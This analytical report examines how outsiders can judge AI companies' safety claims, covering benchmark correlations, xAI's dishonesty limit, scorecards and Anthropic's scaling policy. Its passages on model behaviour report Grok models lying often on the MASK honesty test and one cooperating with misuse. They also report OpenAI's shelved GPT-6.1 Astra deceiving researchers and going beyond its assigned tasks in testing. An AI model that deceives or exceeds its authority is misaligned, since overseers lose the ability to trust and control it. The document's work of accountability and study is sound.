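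Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models. For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if both orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are two invented benchmarks for five models, with 5 as the highest rank:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
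| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety on benchmark A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Safety on benchmark B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

On benchmark A, only the last two models change places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On benchmark B, the squared rank differences are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 14 and give a correlation of 0.3.

Ranking the models by capability almost reproduces their ranking on benchmark A, so a high score there is poor evidence of any work specific to safety. The models may still be getting safer, and capability may not be the cause, since the companies with the most capable models might also spend the most on safety. The exception is Model 4, which scores higher than a more capable rival, and an assessor could ask what its developer did differently.

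Benchmark B mostly measures something other than capability, which may not be safety. Random scores would also tend to have a low correlation with capability. Five models are also too few for a firm conclusion. Of the 120 possible orderings, 41 give a correlation of 0.3 or more, while only 5 give 0.9 or more. Ranks don't show how large the differences between models are, so Ren and colleagues also looked at how steeply safety scores rose with capability.

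### What the 2024 study found

Around half of the benchmarks in the study followed capability closely. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. These are the results for chat models:

| Property and benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
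| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Hard questions for research on supervising AI (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Coping with older kinds of misleading text (ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++) | 0.82, 0.66, 0.46 |
| Avoiding social bias (CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval, ambiguous BBQ questions) | 0.29, 0.33, −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that try to defeat safeguards (three attacks) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
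| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not giving in to a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or hacking (WMDP, three subjects) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse. A developer that improves such a score while making its model more capable has gone against the trend, which is better evidence of safety work than a rise on TruthfulQA. The "around half" applies only to the benchmarks the researchers picked. They left out areas without established benchmarks, such as finding hidden backdoors in a model.

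You can't reliably tell from a property's name whether a metric for it tracks capability. Calibration, for example, is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In chat models, root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, another measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a company can improve a model's score without making its confidence any more trustworthy.

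Warnings from a benchmark's creators do not prevent misuse either. The BBQ bias test includes unambiguous questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions correlated with capability at 0.77, and Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety metric.

These figures describe the models of 2024, and a correlation can change as models do. ANLI may once have measured something distinct from ability, but by 2024 it hardly did. *The MASK Benchmark*, a post introducing a 2025 honesty test also led by Ren, reported a negative correlation between models' honesty and their scale. Its authors were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

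Sycophancy has also changed independently of general progress, at least at xAI. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported a sycophancy rate of 7% for Grok 4 and 19% for the reasoning version of its successor, Grok 4.1. The rate then fell to 4% in Grok 4.20. xAI trained both later models against sycophancy, so training can apparently change the rate a good deal, but not reliably.

### When greater ability does make a model safer

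A model with more medical knowledge is less likely to recommend a lethal combination of drugs. Patients benefit whether the improvement came from a safety team or more computing power. Why, then, should a high correlation with capability count against a safety benchmark?

Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems may cause fewer accidents. But they argue that if a property will improve anyway as models grow, safety researchers may do more good by working on something else, and a company should not present the improvement as the result of its safety work. Their argument assumes that the past trend will continue, which a correlation across existing models cannot guarantee.

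How much it matters that a safety score correlates with general ability depends on what the score is for. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how often the model gives dangerous advice, and the reason for a low rate hardly matters. Someone judging whether a safety team achieves anything needs to separate its contribution from general progress. They can do this directly by testing one model before and after the safety training, with everything else unchanged. Ren and colleagues doubt that norms of controlling for general ability last once a benchmark becomes popular. Early research on image recognition used metrics that controlled for it, they recall, but later work drifted towards metrics that did not.

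Greater ability also brings new dangers, so fewer accidents do not mean less risk overall. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 60% on the text questions in a test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for human experts. The knowledge that helps a model correct a scientist's mistake may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic.

### xAI's limit on lying

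The main fault that Ren and colleagues found in TruthfulQA is that models do better on it simply by knowing more. MASK, which has 1,000 public questions, avoids this fault. Testers put the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, then ask separately what it believes, and compare the answers. They count a lie only if the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) made "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" a condition of release. This was the framework's only numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model. The Grok 4 model card, dated the same day, gave a rate of 43%, so xAI's leading model already met the new limit.

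Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model. xAI wrote that the result did not raise serious concerns because the model was for coding and it did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model had less dangerous knowledge than Grok 4. xAI suggested that the model's safety training might have contributed to the lying by teaching it to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests.

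The card did not mention the 50% limit, though it acknowledged that customers could use the model for general chat. The framework allowed releases whose benefits outweigh the risk shown by a benchmark, such as giving trusted defenders a model with hacking skills, but xAI did not cite this exception for its coding model. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent edits files and runs programs, so a false report about what it has done can cause damage before anyone checks.

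The table shows the figures xAI reported for successive models. Where there are two, the first is for the version that reasons before answering and the second is for the version that does not.

| Model | Questions on which it lied | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47%, 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | 49%, 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
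| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that a few sentences telling the model to be truthful cut the rates from 47% to 21% and from 63% to 54%. xAI wrote in one passage that it had put an honesty instruction in place, but in another that the deployed instructions contained none, so it is unclear whether customers got this benefit. A short instruction can be a useful safeguard if it accompanies every conversation. But a score obtained with it measures the model and the instruction together, and may not apply if another developer leaves the instruction out.

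The 49% for Grok 4.1 is its rate of lying, according to xAI's definition and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. Gallagher mistakenly calls it the honesty rate, which is 51%. xAI wrote that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying, yet Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4. Both can be true if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with the same model before that training.

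The model passed by one point. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the test could not reliably distinguish this model from one that lies half the time. A score just under a limit may make readers suspect that the company trained towards it, but one such score cannot establish that.

xAI kept the 50% limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it published in December to comply with a Californian law. In April 2026 it reported the much lower rate of 27% for Grok 4.20, on a modified version of the test. xAI had penalised harmful tendencies in training, but it thought the improvement might come from the model following instructions better. That same skill had a cost. When its standing instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of the audit's scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. An assessor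 who looked only at the honesty score would have missed this.

By June, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) no longer set a maximum rate of dishonesty and left the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called by its new name, SpaceXAI, released its next model, Grok 4.5, in July. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gave a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and described it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

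The test changed again with MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is reasonable, since an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. But the fall from 27% to 0.67% can't be interpreted, because some of it may come from the new marking. Running both versions on the same model would show how much. Comparing results within the new version is safer, and on that version the rate nearly tripled from 0.67% to 1.90%, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

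The release of the coding model was a case of policy–practice decoupling, because the decision did not match the published criterion. Even when xAI kept to the limit, there may also have been means–ends decoupling. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned AI. A model could be truthful in staged conversations and still pursue harmful aims when it acts on its own. However, outsiders could see the breach only because xAI had published both a number and a result that exceeded it. Its present framework relies on judgement, which may suit a poor proxy better than a fixed limit does, but a similar breach would be much harder to detect.

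### A checklist for a safety score

An assessor can put these questions to a company, or to a research field that uses a benchmark to measure its own progress:

1. Who chose the metric and any limit attached to it? Find out what the company's models already scored at the time. A limit that the current model meets may still be sensible, but the company should be able to explain the number by reference to some harm.
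2. Who can train on it? If the questions are public, or the company wrote them, ask for a result on questions that only an outside tester has seen.
3. What would move the score without moving safety? Likely candidates are greater general ability, an extra line of instructions, more refusals, a more lenient marker, or choosing the best of many versions. Ask for the score with each of these held constant.
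4. How closely does the metric follow capability among recent models? Ask how many models went into the calculation and when someone last repeated it.
5. Did the company test what it sells? The score should cover every mode that customers can choose, including use without the company's own instructions.
6. Has the test or its marking changed? If so, ask for the old and new results on the same model before accepting any trend.
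7. What harm should a bad score predict? Look for incidents, or realistic trials, in which models with worse scores did more damage. Without such evidence, even an honest and stable score may measure something that has little to do with the danger.

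## Comparing public promises with what was done

Outsiders can check whether a company kept its promises even when they cannot measure how safe it is. This check can expose policy–practice decoupling but not means–ends decoupling. The main obstacle is vague wording. Companies often promise to "prioritise" something or "work towards" it, and almost any conduct fits such a promise.

### Turning a promise into an indicator

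An indicator is a statement about a company's conduct that two people with the same evidence should judge in the same way. An assessor can build and score a set of them in five steps:

1. Collect the promises in their original wording and save dated copies, because companies rewrite and remove web pages.
2. Split each promise into single acts. For each act, write down who has to do it, what they have to do, by when, and what trace it would leave in public.
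3. Decide what will count as kept and what will count as broken before looking for evidence. Otherwise the standard tends to drift towards whatever the company happened to do.
4. Ask two people to score each indicator separately, with a quotation to support every decision, and find out why they disagree.
5. Record one of four results: kept, broken, no evidence, or not applicable. Missing evidence is common, and it should not count as a broken promise.

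Two recent promises show how much the public trace matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. The table compares these promises with one of the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023.

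| Promise | Act and date | Public trace | Kept if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No pretraining of the next model before January 2027 | A start date in a later report, ideally confirmed by an outside evaluator | The run began in January or later |
| Anthropic waits 14 days | No use of a new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days after training | None, unless outside evaluators can see usage records | The records show no such use |
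| Companies protect children | Unclear, with no date | Partnerships, policies, reports of abuse | The scorer has to invent a standard |

The 14-day promise is precise, but nobody can score it without access to Anthropic's internal records.

### Sixteen companies' commitments to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough use of this method so far. It splits eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. Two researchers separately gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, and they agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks.

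The rules were fairly strict. Amazon described how it attacked its own models in search of flaws but not what it found, so it got no point for reporting the results. To get the point for empowering a trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and show that it had resources or authority, which only Google and Inflection did. However, the researchers refined their criteria as they scored, which leaves some room for the drift that step 3 is meant to prevent. They published a reason for every decision, so readers can check for it.

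The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The paper gives the average score there as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The figures differ because the text lists the data-analysis firm Palantir among the companies with no points in this area, while the tables give it all three. The companies therefore earned either 8 or 11 of the 48 available points.

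The strongest area, at 92.2%, was labelling AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. Much of that score doesn't reflect any labelling work, because companies that make no models for generating sound or images got the points automatically. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without those indicators, its score falls from 80% to 77%.

A score of 0 meant only that the researchers had not found enough public evidence. If the companies' public statements are true, OpenAI therefore satisfied between 83% and 100% of the indicators, and Apple between 13% and 100%. The scores are good evidence of what companies disclosed but much weaker evidence of what they did. A point did not always mean good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection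 of child sexual exploitation.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgement. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. Besides published documents, the evidence included news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the areas.

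| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− |
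| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape human control. The three leading companies all got their worst grade in this category and their best in information sharing.

The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), published on 7 July, attributes the same finding to a new third-party review. That review was almost certainly the Index, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered on the same day.

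Some of the revised pledges, including Anthropic's, depend on what competitors do. A company cannot break such a pledge as long as one competitor carries on, so an assessor learns nothing by marking it "kept". The assessor should score the company against the wording it first published and record the revision separately. Companies' recent calls for a general pause have a similar problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, the pause would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at once, and the companies have not specified what would trigger or end it.

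The Index reflects a particular view of AI risk. Axios notes that the institute behind it has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models, even though those customers can add their own safety controls. This may explain part of Mistral's grade, but not why the company had published no safety framework.

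Other groups also rate AI companies, including the non-profit SaferAI, which ranks safety frameworks, and the website AI Lab Watch. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, as well as AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. If two of these scorecards agree, it may only be because they are based on the same facts.

### How a scorecard can reward publishing

Suppose scorers give a company a point for a promise only if it has kept the promise and published evidence of doing so. Its score is then the share of promises it has kept multiplied by the share of those it has documented. A company that keeps 60% of its promises and documents 90% of those scores 54%. A competitor that keeps 90% and documents half of those scores 45%, so it ranks lower despite having done more. The competitor could raise its score to 81% by hiring writers to document 90% of the promises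 it has kept, without changing its safety work.

The White House study shows signs of this effect. Its researchers noted that "companies themselves control their scores" through what they publish, and considered this fair because it treated all companies alike. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. The companies did worst on weight security, where publishing details might help a thief. The researchers acknowledged this reason for not publishing, but noted that at least one company had met every indicator in that area.

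One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Companies without a safety framework also got some credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". The institute cannot verify official reports, so it has to assume they are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

Scorecards appear to draw out information. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it a win for transparency that five leading companies had answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. In 2026, five of nine companies answered. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was affecting discussions inside companies and that the answers showed "that they care". But a completed survey doesn't show whether a company cares about safety or about its grade. xAI, which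 had answered before, did not answer in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering may have contributed to the fall, though reviewers also criticised serious incidents and large gaps in its testing.

Scorers can't ignore what companies publish, since xAI's own figures showed that it had breached its limit on lying. They can reduce the problem by giving most credit for evidence that could prove the company wrong, such as full test results, and little for signatures and statements of principle. They can also grade a policy separately from how the company applies it, as the Index does in places. Meta's written policy on protecting whistleblowers got reasonable marks, but reviewers marked the company down for having enforced an agreement forbidding criticism.

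### When a costly act reveals commitment

Another approach is to look for acts that an insincere company would not copy. Economists call these costly signals. In the best-known example, from Michael Spence's work in the 1970s, employers can infer something about an applicant's ability from a degree if able students find degrees easier to earn. This holds even if the course taught them nothing useful.

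For a company, let c be what an act costs in lost sales and time. Let R be what the company gains if outsiders believe that it cares about safety. A sincere company also values the improvement in safety itself, by an amount v, while an insincere company does not. The sincere company acts if R + v is at least c, and the insincere one acts if R is at least c. The act therefore separates them only when

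c − v ≤ R < c.

Suppose a delay costs 10, and a sincere company values the added safety at 4 while an insincere one values it at 0. If the reputation gained by delaying is worth 8, only the sincere company delays, and outsiders can tell the two apart. If it is worth 12, both delay. If it is worth 5, neither does. Outsiders may therefore learn nothing about sincerity from an expensive act when the reward exceeds the expense, and public enthusiasm for safety can make a signal less informative by raising that reward.

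The formula assumes that both companies give up the same amount by acting. If an insincere company had its own reasons to wait, such as late chip deliveries, it would give up little by waiting, and outsiders would mistake a convenient delay for a sacrifice. Outsiders can check for this by asking what a company with no concern for safety would have done in the same position.

Reputation can matter a great deal to these companies. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in. If the method works, competitors copy the practice, which may improve safety but also means that the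 practice no longer distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones.

### OpenAI's shelved model

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's safety standard. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on internal tests in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks it had been given.

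There is a good case that this was a real sacrifice. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. The faults are also relevant to severe risks, since people can easily lose control of a model that deceives them and exceeds its authority.

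But the same faults make for a bad product, so a company that cared only about revenue might also have held the model back, particularly while several states were suing it over its safety claims. OpenAI also had other new models to sell. Gangwar reports that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so holding the model back may have cost OpenAI a month or two of sales of an upgrade.

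The decision shows that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that customers liked but that could help someone build a weapon. Publishing the results of the same tests on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would show whether OpenAI fixed the faults. It would also help to know whether staff kept using the shelved model, because a model that deceives its users can do damage inside the company too. The Index notes that OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

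### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. In the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

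Before the essay appeared, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus for its share offering described a delay of over a month to protect a new model's weights from theft. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that such measures could slow its progress and affect its revenue. This was probably the same delay that the essay describes. Because a false prospectus carries legal risk, the claim is more credible than if it had appeared only in the essay.

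Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about what the delay meant. One pointed out that it came with other expensive steps, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. A third asked whether the delay was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time and computing power on later stages of their training. In that case, Anthropic would have given up very little by delaying. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing Anthropic's schedule from before it decided to wait.

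The possible reward was large. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier and ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). At that valuation, a 1% rise in the share price is worth about $17 billion to shareholders. The shares rose 11.4% on the day of the essay (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal*). This does not show that investors rewarded the delay, because the essay also proposed new laws and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay. Still, there was no sign that the announcement hurt the company with its shareholders.

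The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. The group estimates that the 14-day waiting period would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. This would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

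In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers even the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

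The estimate of two to three days weakens the signal, because a delay that hardly slows Anthropic's research is a smaller sacrifice than six weeks would suggest. But the estimate does not measure what Amodei said the delay was for. The benefit could be far greater than a few days' postponement if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, but the delay will have achieved almost nothing if security and alignment are no better in January. To judge this, outsiders need to know what standard Anthropic set itself and whether the company met it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to tell them.

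One act is also a small sample, and the company chose to publicise it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its interests and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. An assessor should list every known decision in which safety and revenue conflicted, including those the company did not announce, and count how often it chose safety.

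Anthropic will soon face another such decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Extending the delay would be a much stronger signal if a competitor had released a better model in the meantime.

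## Reading a safety framework for what it binds the company to do

Anthropic's leaders chose the six-week delay at the time, and they could have chosen otherwise. A safety framework is meant to settle such questions before anyone knows how much money it will cost to hold a model back. Whether it does so usually depends on a few clauses. Several of the important ones in Anthropic's policy have been in footnotes and appendices, so a press release or summary is a poor guide to them.

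### Six questions to ask of the text

It helps to pick one threshold and follow it through the whole document:

1. What is the threshold? Copy the exact definition and ask whether two informed people could disagree about a particular model. If the definition combines two conditions and nobody can measure one of them, the threshold may never apply.
2. Who decides that a model has crossed it? Look for named posts, and for what happens when the evidence is unclear.
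3. What must the company then do? Separate "will" from "may", "aim to" and "as appropriate". Check whether the company has already defined the safeguard or only promises to define it later.
4. Who can waive the requirement? Search for interim measures, exceptions, and any permission to depart from the text as long as the company reports it.
5. How can the company change the text? Find out who has to approve a change and whether outsiders get any notice.
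6. What happens if a competitor goes ahead? A competitor's conduct may allow the company to lower its safeguards or oblige it to raise them. Note who judges the competitor.

A reader should be able to restate each clause in the form "If X judges that a model can do Y, the company must do Z unless W." If the reader cannot complete that sentence, or if W is the situation most likely to arise, the clause does little to bind the company.

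### Scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assess the frameworks of 12 companies against a much longer list, of 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, the non-profit whose ratings feed into the AI Safety Index. Ideally, a company states how much risk it will accept and turns that into paired measurements of danger, such as a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, and protection, such as the share of attacks that its filters stop. If the danger reaches a set level, the protection has to reach a matching level, or the company pauses.

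No framework came close to this. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Best practice of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
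| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance arrangements from older industries without waiting for new science. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps, including pausing development.

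Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present in the document, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, and they conclude that the frameworks work better for improving a company's own procedures than for helping outsiders hold it to account. A high score is also weak evidence that a promise will last, since Anthropic, the top scorer, replaced its central promise early the next year.

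### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the policy's overhaul, took effect in May 2025. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

One threshold in Anthropic's policy was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decided whether a model had reached it. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, but did not need their consent. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the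 threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

The model then needed protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) against persistent misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. If these were not ready, the same two officials could approve interim measures that gave equal assurance. Otherwise, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to rarely have to withdraw a model or delete weights, since interim measures were available.

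The higher thresholds required ASL-4, including security against state-backed attackers, but Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 involved. Its promises were therefore less specific for the most expensive safeguards than for those it could nearly provide already.

Version 2.2 also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who had or could request access to the systems that handle model weights. Later that month Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. It argued that weapons misuse would require many people to have a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The reasoning may be sound, but the company changed the commitment shortly before it took effect.

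### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security against state attackers is now among the recommendations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

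Anthropic then amended the policy four times in under five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) dates from April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) from July. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Versions 3.1 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic must pause training if it lacks the required security | No general duty to pause; Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations | 3.1 adds that Anthropic may consider pausing in other situations too |
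| Competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a competitor nears a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic must add safeguards if it has a clear lead or if all relevant competitors have strong ones | No change noted |
| External review | Anthropic seeks outside experts' feedback, often after the decision | An outsider must review a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions | 3.2 lets the Trust request a review and approve the reviewers; 3.4 lets several reviewers divide a report |

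Anthropic also took on two new duties in version 3.0. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The report must cover its most dangerous internal models as well as those it sells. Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments.

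Some of these duties allow exceptions. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either maintain it or report that it has departed from it. The company can therefore drop a safeguard without breaking the policy, although it says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. The board must approve changes to the policy after consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

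External review shows why the footnotes matter. Anthropic's main table lists its plans for when AI greatly speeds up AI research, including Risk Reports "subject to external review". According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The full clause requires a public review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. Otherwise Anthropic needs a review only if the Trust asks for one, and that review may be private. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but that check does not cover results.

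The Roadmap has produced at least one concrete result. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early, using an automated system. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, so the record is good evidence that it did the work, but weaker evidence of how well the filters would stop a determined attacker.

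### What happens if a competitor goes ahead

Anthropic's policy has always had some exception for competitors, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next major version, in 2024, extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have pressed the American government to regulate. The 2024 clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as unconditional.

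Version 3.4 describes three situations in an appendix:

- Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
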